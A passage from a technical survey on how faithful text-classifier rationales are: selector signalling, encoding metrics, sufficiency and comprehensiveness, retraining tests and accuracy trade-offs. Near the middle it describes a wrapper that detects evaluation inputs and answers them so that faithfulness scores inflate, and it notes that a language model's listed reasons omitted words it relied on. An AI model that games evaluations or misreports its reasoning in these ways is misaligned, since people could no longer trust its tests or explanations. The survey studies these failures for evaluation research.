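Zheng and colleagues use this kind of construction to argue that select-then-predict models are not interpretable by design. They start with an ordinary, uninterpretable classifier that reads the whole text. A selector then encodes the classifier's output in its choice of words, and a predictor learns to recover the output from those words. In a less obvious version, the selector picks the three most positive words if the output is positive and the three most negative if it is negative. Finally, a single neural network learns to imitate the classifier and selector together. The result looks like any other select-then-predict model, with sensible rationales, but the hidden classifier still determines the decision.

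They conclude that accepting a rationale without knowing why the selector chose it is little better than accepting an unexplained prediction. They compare a rationale to the numbers an image classifier computes just before its last step. Those numbers also summarise the input and determine the output, but few people would call them an explanation.

The construction shows only what is possible. To study how trained selectors behave, Zheng and colleagues trained two models on single sentences from film reviews, one with HardKuma masks and one with Lei and colleagues' sampled masks. They then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a near-synonym, such as "piece" with "slice". People checked 100 replacements and judged that 91 kept the same sentiment and that the same rationale still suited all 91.

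When replacing a word left the prediction unchanged, the selection still changed in 33.5% of cases for HardKuma and 22.6% for sampled masks. With HardKuma, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away. Graduate students with machine-learning experience also saw ten of the model's decisions, then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, about chance level.

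These results support the claim that people can't predict what a selector will do. They are weaker evidence of signalling, because a selector may switch between two almost equally good phrases after a small change without passing on any hidden information.

### Measuring the extra information

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that joint training can favour signalling. Suppose the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and every selected feature adds to the penalty. The best solution then selects at most one feature per input. For example, with two classes, the selector can pick one token for "positive" and none for "negative". The selection can also encode uncertainty, because a text with D tokens has 2ᴰ possible selections and the predictor can learn a different probability for each.

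In Jethani and colleagues' most striking example, L2X classified images of handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from one pixel per image, often a pixel in the background. To test whether the pixels themselves identified the digit, they trained a separate classifier, EVAL-X, on images with randomly hidden pixels. This training let EVAL-X learn how visible pixels relate to the digit without learning the selector's code. Given the pixels L2X selected, EVAL-X was 11.4% accurate, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

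Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this idea into a definition. A selection method encodes if, for some of its selections v with values a,

P(label | the tokens at v are a, and the selector chose v) ≠ P(label | the tokens at v are a)

A selector encodes the label when knowing that it chose these tokens reveals more about the label than the tokens alone do. A selector that always picks the same positions can't do this, because its choice carries no information.

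They test the definition on reviews of the form "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The ending determines which adjective describes the film. If both endings are equally common and each adjective is independently equally likely to be good or bad, a review whose second adjective is "hollow" is negative about the film with probability 0.75, because "hollow" describes the film half the time and the other adjective, which is bad half the time, describes it otherwise. But if a selector that always picks the adjective describing the film has picked "hollow", the probability is 1. The selector's choice reveals how the review ended, even though the rationale doesn't include the ending.

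This selector would also pass the third module's check. It discards only the ending and the adjective that doesn't describe the film, which together provide no information about the label. Puli and colleagues prove that such a selection can get the best possible score on ROAR, a test that trains a new classifier on the text without the rationale.

EVAL-X does better, but it can still rank a selection that encodes above one that doesn't when the rationale can contain just one item. It scores a selection by the average log probability that its classifier assigns to the correct label. The selector above would score log 0.75 = −0.29. Always selecting the second adjective doesn't encode, but it is less informative and would score only −0.56. The best possible score, 0, requires both the relevant adjective and the ending, so only selections that don't encode can reach it.

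This also limits REAL-X, the training method that Jethani and colleagues based on EVAL-X. REAL-X trains the predictor on random selections, so it can't learn the selector's code. In their simulations, one feature determined which of the others mattered. REAL-X always selected this feature, while the jointly trained methods selected it only 24% to 62% of the time. But when Puli and colleagues restricted REAL-X to selecting one feature in a similar simulation, it made the same choice as an encoding selector on at least 80% of the inputs.

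*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports another weakness of EVAL-X. In its experiment, the rationales for film reviews consisted of tokens associated with the label a model had already predicted, and used no other information from the model. With ten tokens per review, EVAL-X classified up to 83.7% of the reviews correctly. Like the three most positive words in Zheng and colleagues' construction, these tokens match the predicted label but don't show how the model reached it.

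Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is α times the mutual information between the label and the selector's choice, given the selected tokens. For the selector that reveals the ending, this information is about 0.22. With their setting of α = 20, the score falls from −0.29 to −4.6, below the −0.69 for guessing between two equally common labels. They prove that a large enough α ranks any given encoding method below any honest one. In practice, trained models estimate both terms, and estimation errors can make the ranking wrong.

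They used the score, called STRIPE-X, on explanations by Llama 3, a language model from 2024. The model had to classify the two-adjective reviews and list every word it had relied on. In over 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that described the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective did so. Its explanations scored −2.78. Llama 3 isn't a select-then-predict model, but its word lists had the same defect.

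### How a full stop can come to mean "positive"

These codes must emerge during training, since nobody designs them. Liu and colleagues investigated how this can start, using reviews that earlier researchers had already cleaned of misleading correlations. They trained a selector only to keep about 10% of each review, not to help the prediction. They then trained a predictor on these fragments to classify opinions about the smell of beer. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, almost matching a predictor trained on the full text. But the full-text predictor was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments, which suggests that they contained little real opinion.

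The 58% may be somewhat too low, because the full-text predictor was never trained on fragments. The predictor that scored 95% did not do as well on new reviews, so it had largely learned accidental patterns in its training set. Nothing rewarded this selector for treating positive and negative reviews differently. The experiment therefore shows only that a flexible predictor can learn to rely on meaningless tokens, which is the first step towards a code.

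The selector then learns from the predictor. Suppose 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews all contain both a full stop and a comma, so the presence of a full stop doesn't help predict a review's label. By chance, the selector picks the full stop in 550 of the positive reviews and 450 of the negative ones, and the comma in the rest. Because 55% of the selected full stops come from positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat a full stop as slightly positive. The selector can then reduce the loss by picking full stops more often in positive reviews. If it reaches 900 positive and 100 negative, a selected full stop indicates a positive review 90% of the time.

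In general, a token T can be independent of the label Y in the data and still depend on it once the selector g has chosen:

P(Y | T) = P(Y), but P(Y | T, g) ≠ P(Y)

This is encoding as Puli and colleagues define it. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier work overlooked it by treating the selected fragments as an unbiased sample of the data. In a real example, which they admit they picked for effect, the model correctly labelled a review of a beer's appearance as positive and selected a single full stop as the rationale.

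### An attacker and other remedies

The proposed remedy is the attacker described in the previous section. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review and reverse the prediction. Training then teaches the predictor to treat full stops as neutral, with a probability of 0.5. Words like "superb" are harder for the attacker to exploit because fewer negative reviews contain them.

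Some negative reviews contain real praise, and the attacker may select it. Liu and colleagues show that the predictor can still learn the right label if praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. In the worst case, praise is equally common in both, so half of the examples train the predictor to give the praise a probability of 1 of being positive, and the other half train it to give 0.5. The best prediction is the average, 0.75, which is still positive.

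FR, a method from 2022, instead uses one encoder, the part of the network that turns tokens into vectors, for both the selector and the predictor. This makes it harder for the predictor to specialise in meaningless fragments, because the same encoder must also represent full texts well enough for the selector. Liu and colleagues combined their attacker with both FR and ordinary joint training. The table gives the F1 score for overlap with human-marked passages when about 20% of each beer review and 10% of each hotel review is selected.

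| Reviews and aspect | Ordinary | Ordinary with attacker | FR | FR with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, look | 72.1 | 76.2 | 80.2 | 82.7 |
| Beer, smell | 49.8 | 54.5 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Beer, feel | 58.8 | 59.7 | 51.7 | 53.7 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |

FR alone usually did better than ordinary training, but it did worse on the feel of beer. The attacker raised the score of both methods in all 12 combinations of aspect and rationale length that Liu and colleagues tried, including six not shown here. It also raised FR's score when BERT replaced the smaller networks, for example from 26.4 to 33.6 for look. Each text result comes from a single random starting point. Because the scores rose consistently, chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but it could explain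 some of the small gains.

The attacker's success rate is more direct evidence about signalling than overlap with human marks is. After ordinary training, the attacker could reverse the predictor's label in a large share of the beer reviews. With the remedy, it succeeded about half the time, roughly the same rate as random guessing. This shows the predictor no longer relied on the patterns this attacker could find, but a different attacker might find others.

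Invariant rationalization, which Chang, Zhang, Yu and Jaakkola proposed in 2020, addresses misleading correlations in the data. It divides the training texts into groups called environments, such as reviews from different sources. One predictor receives only the rationale, and another also receives the text's environment. If the second predicts better, the relation between the rationale and the label must differ between environments, so training penalizes the selector. This can discourage the selector from using a clue like "Reuters" that works for only some sources. The method doesn't necessarily prevent signalling, because a selector that uses full stops for "positive" can use the same code in every environment.

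### Faithful to the predictor, but not to the whole system

Defenders of select-then-predict models can reply that these failures don't break the guarantee. If the predictor saw only a full stop, highlighting the full stop faithfully shows its input. Readers can also see from the highlight that something is wrong, as they can from a highlighted "Reuters". Liu and colleagues don't dispute that such a rationale is faithful to the model's prediction, but they object that it misrepresents how the text relates to the label in the data.

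The reply is correct for the predictor, but users receive the output of the whole system. When the selector signals its own classification, it makes the decision before the predictor receives any words, and the rationale omits the evidence for that decision. The warning also works only if the selected words look odd. "Very" would look reasonable in the rationale for a favourable review, and so would the three most positive words in the text.

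The weights of a linear classifier with a suppressor word misrepresent only the data, not the classifier, and a longer list of contributions can include any important ones that a short list omits. With a neural selector, however, even the complete selection doesn't show how the rejected words influenced which words were selected.

The defence is stronger when people can inspect the selector. In Yessenalina and colleagues' linear model, the choice of sentences depends on the whole document, but anyone with the weights can recompute every sentence's score and see why the model rejected some of them.

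## Measuring whether a rationale is faithful

People can recompute the choices of a linear selector but not those of a neural network, so researchers usually test a rationale by shortening the text and recording how the prediction changes. The two most common measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, are part of the ERASER benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

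Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class for the full text x. For a rationale r, the measures are

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

The class stays the same even if the model would choose a different one for the shortened text. A low sufficiency value means that the rationale alone gives nearly the same prediction. A high comprehensiveness value means that the prediction depended on the rationale.

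The next table shows both measures for the review "great acting slow plot moving", which the example logistic regression labels positive with probability 0.786.

| Rationale | Probability from rationale alone | Probability without rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.711 | 0.525 | 0.075 | 0.261 |
| great, moving | 0.858 | 0.310 | −0.072 | 0.476 |
| great, acting | 0.786 | 0.426 | 0 | 0.360 |
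| great, moving, slow | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.055 | 0.286 |
| all five words | 0.786 | 0.426 | 0 | 0.360 |

"Great, moving" does better than "great, acting" on both measures, even though "great, acting" reproduces the prediction exactly. The contributions that "great, acting" leaves out, including the large ones of "moving" and "slow", cancel out, so its values on both measures are the same as those of the whole review. Adding "slow" to "great, moving" makes both values worse, even though the reader learns more about how the classifier reached its score.

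This happens because, in a linear classifier with 0/1 features, deleting a word from the text changes the score by exactly that word's contribution. If the contributions in the rationale add up to R, the score is b + R for the rationale alone and f(x) − R for the rest of the text, where b is the bias and f(x) is the score of the full text. Both measures therefore depend on the rationale only through R, and a larger R improves both. The k words with the highest signed contributions get the best values that any k words can get, so the test adds no information about them beyond the contributions themselves.

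A negative sufficiency value means that the model is more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text. "Great, moving" has a value of −0.072 because it leaves out "slow". *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) gives a similar example from a film review, in which the marked words "the greatest family-oriented" make the positive class more probable than the whole sentence does. Lower values are usually treated as better, so such a rationale scores better than one that reproduces the prediction exactly, even though it gives a one-sided account of the text.

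A negative comprehensiveness value means that the model becomes more confident in its prediction when the rationale is removed. If the rationale in the example were only "slow", the value would be −0.105. DeYoung and colleagues call a negative value counter-intuitive if the rationale was the reason for the prediction. It makes sense, however, if the rationale is evidence against the predicted class.

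### Averages, class changes and an empty text as baseline

Both measures depend on the length of the rationale, so for methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They call this average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For a BERT-based classifier of film reviews, LIME's average comprehensiveness was 0.187 and its average sufficiency was 0.093. Assigning tokens random scores gave 0.058 and 0.330.

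Other researchers remove one word at a time until none is left, measure how far the probability has fallen from its original value after each removal, and average these falls. In the example, removing the words in order from highest contribution to lowest gives falls of 0.261, 0.476, 0.554, 0.536 and 0.360, which average 0.437. The fall shrinks after the third word because the remaining words oppose the prediction, so removing them raises the probability.

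A simpler test counts how often removing the rationale changes the predicted class. Removing one of Martens and Provost's explanations always does so, by definition. The count doesn't reflect how much the predicted class's probability changes. In a two-class task, it includes a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 but not one from 0.99 to 0.51.

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) noticed in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* that a model's default prediction can distort the scores. One of their examples is a harmless Wikipedia comment, "makes sense . have a good one .", in which annotators had nothing to mark as a personal attack. The empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971, on a reversed scale where 1 is best, because the model predicts "no attack" even for empty text.

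Their remedy is to compare each fall in probability with D, the fall from the full text to an empty one:

normalised sufficiency = 1 − (m(x) − m(r))/D

normalised comprehensiveness = (m(x) − m(x without r))/D

They clip both results to lie between 0 and 1, where 1 is best. In the example, an empty text has a probability of 0.426, so D is 0.360. "Great" gets 0.79 for sufficiency and 0.72 for comprehensiveness. "Great, moving" and "great, acting" both get 1 on both measures, so the normalised scores no longer distinguish them. Clipping avoids rewarding one-sided rationales, but it hides the difference between totals of 1.6 and 2.1.

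Neither version penalises a rationale for being too long, and the whole text would get a perfect normalised score. Carton and colleagues therefore also delete increasing shares of the rationale at random and plot how quickly the scores fall. If sufficiency falls slowly, the rationale contains many irrelevant or redundant words. If comprehensiveness also falls quickly, the words are redundant rather than irrelevant, because those deleted from the rationale return to the rest of the text and serve as evidence there. Human rationales for film reviews showed this pattern.

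### Exact explanations with different scores

Two models can get different scores even if both explanations are exact. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with two linear models that have four 0/1 features:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both f₁ and f₂ output 1 when all the features are present. Removing the features of f₁ in order of their contributions lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so its average comprehensiveness is 0.75, compared with 0.90 for f₂. Average sufficiency is 0.50 for f₁ and 0.35 for f₂. f₂ does better on both measures only because it relies mostly on one feature.

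The way a model combines words also affects the score. Deleting one of two words has no effect if either is enough for the prediction, but removes their whole effect if both are required. Edin and colleagues built a model of each kind and tried every possible order of removal. Average scores ranged from 0.325 to 0.6 for the model that requires only one word of each pair and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the model that requires both, so even the best explanation of the first model scores lower than the worst explanation of the second.

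They therefore rescale each average by the lowest and highest values possible for the same model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest)/(highest − lowest)

With this correction, f₁ and f₂ both get the best possible scores, 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency. Any linear classifier with 0/1 features also gets these scores if its words are ranked by signed contribution. Longer texts have too many orders to try them all, so Edin and colleagues estimate the limits with beam search, which took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens.

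In tests with twelve language models, the highest possible average comprehensiveness on short Yelp reviews was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalising the scores often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but seldom changed the order of explanation methods for the same model. On one set of news articles, the rank correlation between original and normalised comprehensiveness scores was 0.90 for methods and 0.25 for models. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compared models without normalising.

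Carton and colleagues found the same problem when they scored identical human rationales with several models, including linear and neural classifiers. On five of six datasets, sufficiency was worse for RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, than for logistic regression or a random forest (a collection of decision trees), although RoBERTa was the most accurate. Comprehensiveness was very low for the simpler models. This may be partly because a less confident classifier has less probability to lose, whatever is deleted.

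### Why the measures treat the two routes differently

A researcher applying the measures to a select-then-predict model has to decide whether to run the selector again on the shortened text. If the selector doesn't run again, the predictor receives the same tokens as before, so sufficiency is exactly 0 for every rationale, even a single full stop. DeYoung and colleagues regard these models as inherently faithful and don't report sufficiency or comprehensiveness for them.

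Running the selector again can give a very different result. Camburu and colleagues' toy model selects "very" from "The movie was very good" and rates the film 1. The next table treats the model's ratings as probabilities.

| Measure | Selection held fixed | Selector run again |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0 | 0.5 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.5 | 0.2 |

As in the select-again test, the rating falls to 0.5 when the selector receives only "very". When the selector receives the sentence without "very", it selects "good", and the rating is 0.8. If the selection is fixed, removing "very" leaves the predictor with no words, so comprehensiveness only measures how far the rating was from its default. Comprehensiveness would be the same for any other rationale with a rating of 1.

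Running the selector again on its own rationale exposes the signalling here, but it can also make a model that doesn't signal look unfaithful. A selector that always keeps 20% of its input would keep only 4% of the original text after the second run, and the resulting probability might be low only because of that fixed budget.

A researcher can also bypass the selector and give the discarded words to the predictor. But the predictor was trained only on selected words, so the discarded words may be unlike its training data. An ordinary classifier is trained on full texts, so both the rationale and the discarded words are unlike its training data.

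A select-then-predict model with a sufficiency of 0 is therefore not necessarily more faithful than a linear classifier with 0.05. The 0 follows from the model's design, while the 0.05 depends on how many words the threshold rule kept. It is fair to compare rationales of the same length for the same model, such as those chosen by a linear classifier's contributions and by LIME's scores for that classifier. A comparison between the two kinds of model should treat each selector and its predictor as one system, rerun the whole system on every shortened text, and correct for the range of scores each system can reach. Even then, the result shows how much the deleted words mattered to the system, not which words the predictor received.

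### Shortened texts and retraining

Deleting "acting is superb" and "moved me" from the original example review leaves "The plot drags, but the and the ending". If a neural network becomes less confident, the cause may be the missing evidence or that it wasn't trained on text like this. This problem doesn't affect faithfulness measurements for a linear classifier with 0/1 features, which applies the same weights to any set of words.

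ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tries to separate the two causes. Hooker and colleagues proposed it for images in 2019, and Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text. The procedure is as follows:

1. Score the tokens in every text with an explanation method.
2. Replace the top 10% with a mask token, in both the training and the test texts.
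3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance.
4. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on, and compare the results with those for randomly masked tokens.

If the method found important words, masking them and retraining the model should reduce performance faster than masking random words. But performance may not fall faster if the text contains the same evidence twice. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model could rely on "great" alone. When "great" is masked, the retrained model can learn from "liked", so performance stays high even though the explanation was right. Linear classifiers with correlated words have the same problem. If "special" has all the weight and "effects" has none, retraining without "special" moves the weight to "effects".

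Madsen and colleagues therefore compute the scores again after each round of masking, using the newly trained model. "Liked" then gets a high score in the second round and is masked next. They checked this recursive version on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were related to the label. The other twelve shared noise with those four, as suppressors do. With a linear model's weights as the explanation, the recursive version matched the result of removing the four informative features first, while ordinary ROAR did not.

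They then tested four explanation methods on eight datasets with two kinds of neural network. They summarised each result as the area between the curves for random masking and for the method, as a percentage of the largest area possible. No method was best everywhere. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Integrated Gradients scored 56.7% with RoBERTa but −13.9% with an older type of network, worse than random masking.

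Masking can also leak the label. If "bad" is masked only in negative reviews, any "bad" that remains indicates a positive review. The leak raises the new model's performance and makes the explanation look less faithful than it is. Madsen and colleagues argue that it can't make an explanation look more faithful.

The main objection to retraining is that it replaces the model that needed explaining. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test measures how faithful a method is for a type of model on a task, not for one trained model. Someone can use the test to help choose an explanation method, but not to establish whether the rationale for a particular decision is faithful.

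### Models that learn from masked texts

Another solution is to prepare the model for shortened texts during training. In 2021, Hase and colleagues suggested adding randomly masked copies of the texts to the training data. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) compares this training with ordinary fine-tuning. When all the tokens were masked, models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than a rule that always chooses the most common class. The models trained on masked texts at least matched that rule, as a model that handles missing words sensibly should.

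Masked training did not reduce performance on complete texts, but it took about twice as many passes through the data and was unstable on two artificial reasoning tasks. It doesn't help explain a model already in use, because it produces a different one. But if the masking-trained model is deployed, the test applies to the model that makes the decisions, which is the advantage of masked training over ROAR.

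### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

A model can also score highly just because of how it responds to the test inputs. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, by Hsia and colleagues, demonstrates this with a wrapper around existing BERT classifiers. A second BERT model detects whether an input is a complete text, a rationale or a text without its rationale. The wrapper returns the original prediction for a complete text. It assigns a probability of 1 to the class that the rationale supports when the input is the rationale, and a probability of 0 to that class when the input is the text without its rationale.

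They reversed the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. The sum of the two measures is then m(r) − m(x without r), which can't exceed 1. For "great, moving" in the example, the sum is 0.858 − 0.310 = 0.548. The table shows the average sum before and after they added the wrapper, with the top 10% of tokens as the rationale.

| Explanation method | Film reviews, before | Film reviews, after | Yes/no questions, before | Yes/no questions, after |
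|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

The classification F1 score stayed at 92.4 for film reviews and 58.4 for the questions, and readers would have seen the same explanations. Even random words scored higher with the wrapper than the real explanations did without it.

Such a wrapper has to be built deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that published scores are inflated. But Hsia and colleagues argue that a benchmark should be safe to optimise, and training a network directly on these measures could lead it to behave similarly. Masked training makes the shortened texts familiar to the classifier, but a developer could still add a detector afterwards. The trick doesn't work on a linear classifier with 0/1 features, because its contributions and constant fix the probabilities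 of the full text, the rationale and the remainder, so the scores can't change unless the explanation does.

### What sufficiency captures

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested whether sufficiency shows how informative a rationale is. They used human rationales from six datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment, hate speech and finding names, and trained four language models with 110 to 160 million parameters. They reasoned that if a low sufficiency value means a rationale is informative, a model should easily learn which tokens belong to the rationale, and training the model to attend to those tokens should improve its predictions.

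Neither expectation was confirmed. Across the datasets, sufficiency was unrelated to how well models identified the rationale tokens. For BERT, lower sufficiency values were associated with larger gains from attention training (a correlation of −0.49), but with only six datasets this was far from statistically significant.

For individual texts, the relation was often reversed. Kamp and colleagues compared the 10% of texts with the highest sufficiency values with the 10% with the lowest. On the task where each model had gained most from attention training, the high-value group had a higher share of correct predictions, by 75 percentage points for GPT-Neo, 62 for BERT, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT. They conclude that sufficiency mainly measures how the rest of the text affects the prediction, and suggest renaming it "contextual impact".

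This pattern follows partly from how the value is calculated. Kamp and colleagues used the probability of the correct class, whereas ERASER uses that of the predicted class. The correct class's probability can fall by 0.6 only if it was at least 0.6 on the full text, in which case the prediction is correct. A value of −0.6 means that this probability was at most 0.4 on the full text, so in a two-class task the prediction is wrong. The gap between the groups is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The new name still fits the formula, because a value near 0 means only that adding the rest of the text made little difference. Using mask tokens instead of deleting words gave similar values.

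In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) also found sufficiency unreliable as a sign of quality in a medical application. They trained two models to identify the site of a cancer from pathology reports. Their extra training examples were 96,679 passages that specialists had highlighted, and they also tried leaving out those with poor sufficiency. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the cancer sites.

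| Training data | Basic model | Model with phrase-level attention |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.567 | 0.597 |
| With all highlighted passages | 0.571 | 0.617 |
| Without the least sufficient passages | 0.586 | 0.620 |
| With a stricter sufficiency limit | 0.580 | 0.610 |
| With more reports instead | 0.611 | 0.625 |

The mild filter helped the basic model a little, but the stricter one made the other model perform worse than it did with no filter. These results show whether filtering by sufficiency selects useful training examples, not whether rationales are faithful. A passage can be a good example for a new model even if an earlier model didn't use it.

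### When the criteria disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines why different faithfulness tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The paper is a formal analysis and includes no experiments on trained models. It describes each test by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

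They rewrite eight existing criteria in this form and sort them into three groups. Some check whether importance scores match the changes in the model's output. Others check whether altering the highlighted features changes the output, as comprehensiveness does. The rest check whether the highlighted features are enough to preserve the output, as sufficiency does. ROAR doesn't fit the scheme because it changes the model.

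To prove that the criteria can conflict, they construct a model with four features. Scaled to a full-input probability of 1, it gives these values for three rationales:

| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Features 2 and 3 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Features 3 and 4 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Features 2 and 3 score best on sufficiency, while features 3 and 4 score best on comprehensiveness. Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the probability by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 respectively. Infidelity measures the squared error in predicting such changes, so an explanation that lists exactly these numbers gets a perfect score. But its top two features, 1 and 2, are the worst rationale on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

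Sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict only when features interact. In a linear classifier with 0/1 features, they always rank rationales in the same order, because both depend only on the rationale's total contribution R. The feature contributions also predict every change in the score exactly, so their infidelity is zero when measured on the score instead of the probability.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are not measurement errors. Highlighting a phrase could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that those words are enough to support it, and calling the highlight "faithful" doesn't specify which. The same ambiguity affects the two kinds of text classifier. Infidelity directly tests a linear classifier's contributions, which are claims about how much each word added to the score, whereas a selector's rationale is a claim about what the predictor received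 and can be confirmed without any of the eight criteria.

They suggest choosing a criterion to suit the explanation's purpose, and use US credit law as an example. A lender that rejects an application must state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting the factors with the largest Shapley values, measured against an approved applicant. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor named. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check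 it.

Shanklin and colleagues find good legal grounds for comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, but none that settle how to divide a joint effect. They don't conclude that the notice should always list the factors with the largest individual effects. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, and a ranking by individual effects would leave both out.

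## What rationale selection costs in accuracy

A classifier that gives faithful rationales can still make more mistakes than one that gives none, for three possible reasons. The classifier may be linear when a neural network would do better on the task. Its predictor may receive only part of the text. Or its selector and predictor may be less accurate because they were trained jointly rather than separately.

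Each loss of accuracy needs its own comparison. To measure the first, researchers compare a linear classifier with a stronger model on the same full texts. To measure the second, they compare a predictor trained on rationales with a similar network trained on full texts. To measure the third, they compare jointly and separately trained models that select the same share of the text. Reading contributions from a linear classifier doesn't change its predictions, so only the first loss applies to it. A select-then-predict model with a neural predictor mostly avoids the first loss but has the second, and also the third if its modules train together.

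### Linear classifiers against newer models

Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025), in *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*, compared linear classifiers that use TF-IDF values with neural models on 22 datasets. The neural models were fine-tuned (trained further) on each task and included RoBERTa and several open large language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. The table shows macro F1 scores, which average F1 over classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. The linear column gives the better result of an SVM and a logistic regression.

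| Task | Linear | RoBERTa | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, 20 topics | 89.8 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| Scientific abstracts, 11 fields | 91.7 | 90.5 | 91.9 |
| News articles, 4 topics (AG News) | 91.8 | 94.2 | 95.7 |
| Yelp reviews, 2 classes | 94.9 | 97.9 | 99.4 |
| Medical abstracts, 23 topics | 72.9 | 77.8 | 83.1 |
| Film-review sentences, 2 classes | 79.1 | 93.2 | 96.5 |
| Film-review sentences, 5 classes | 34.8 | 53.8 | 58.7 |
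| Questions, 6 types | 68.8 | 95.5 | 96.1 |

On the newsgroup posts and scientific abstracts, the linear classifier came within a point of Llama 3.1 and beat RoBERTa. The neural models read at most 256 tokens of each text, which may have hurt their results on longer ones. On single sentences from film reviews, Llama 3.1 was 17 to 24 points ahead. A linear classifier can misjudge some words in a long text and still be right, because many others can point to the topic, whereas a short review sentence may contain only one word that expresses an opinion.

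*When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024) suggests that word order is not the main explanation for the gap on film reviews, even though "not good, but funny" and "not funny, but good" have the same bag of words. Researchers scrambled the words of texts that RoBERTa had classified correctly. Scrambling hardly affected performance on film-review sentences, but reduced it much more on yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and on choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event (COPA).

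RoBERTa therefore probably leads on film reviews in large part because it had already learned about words from a huge collection of other texts. A linear classifier trained on fewer than 10,000 sentences can't learn a useful weight for a word that rarely or never occurs in them.

Linear classifiers have a more basic problem with questions about a passage. A word in the passage adds the same amount to the score whatever the question is, so even with more training texts, the classifier can't check an answer against the passage unless someone adds features that compare the two.

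### Long documents

Long documents can favour linear classifiers, because many neural models read only the beginning. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined this with legal texts in *Linear Classifier*. In two of their tasks, the model identifies the articles that a state violated or allegedly violated in cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In a third, it sorts US Supreme Court opinions by subject.

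BERT normally reads only the first 512 tokens of a document. An earlier team split each document into up to 64 segments of 128 tokens, ran BERT on each segment and combined the results with another network. The table shows micro F1 scores, which pool the decisions for all classes. The adjusted SVM has a separate cutoff for each label, chosen to improve results on rare labels.

| Task | Linear SVM | Adjusted SVM | BERT, first 512 tokens | BERT, segments |
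|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights, violated articles | 64.0 | 68.6 | 61.9 | 71.2 |
| Human rights, alleged violations | 72.8 | 76.1 | 69.8 | 79.7 |
| US Supreme Court | 78.1 | 78.9 | 67.1 | 68.3 |

Reading more of each document raised BERT from below the plain SVM to above the adjusted one in the human rights cases, but it made little difference in the Supreme Court opinions, where BERT stayed about ten points behind. Versions of BERT trained on legal texts reached 76.4 and 76.6 on the opinions, so BERT's main weakness on this task was probably its limited knowledge of legal language. The plain SVM trained in 28 seconds on the first task, while BERT took several hours.

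### Comparisons from 2026

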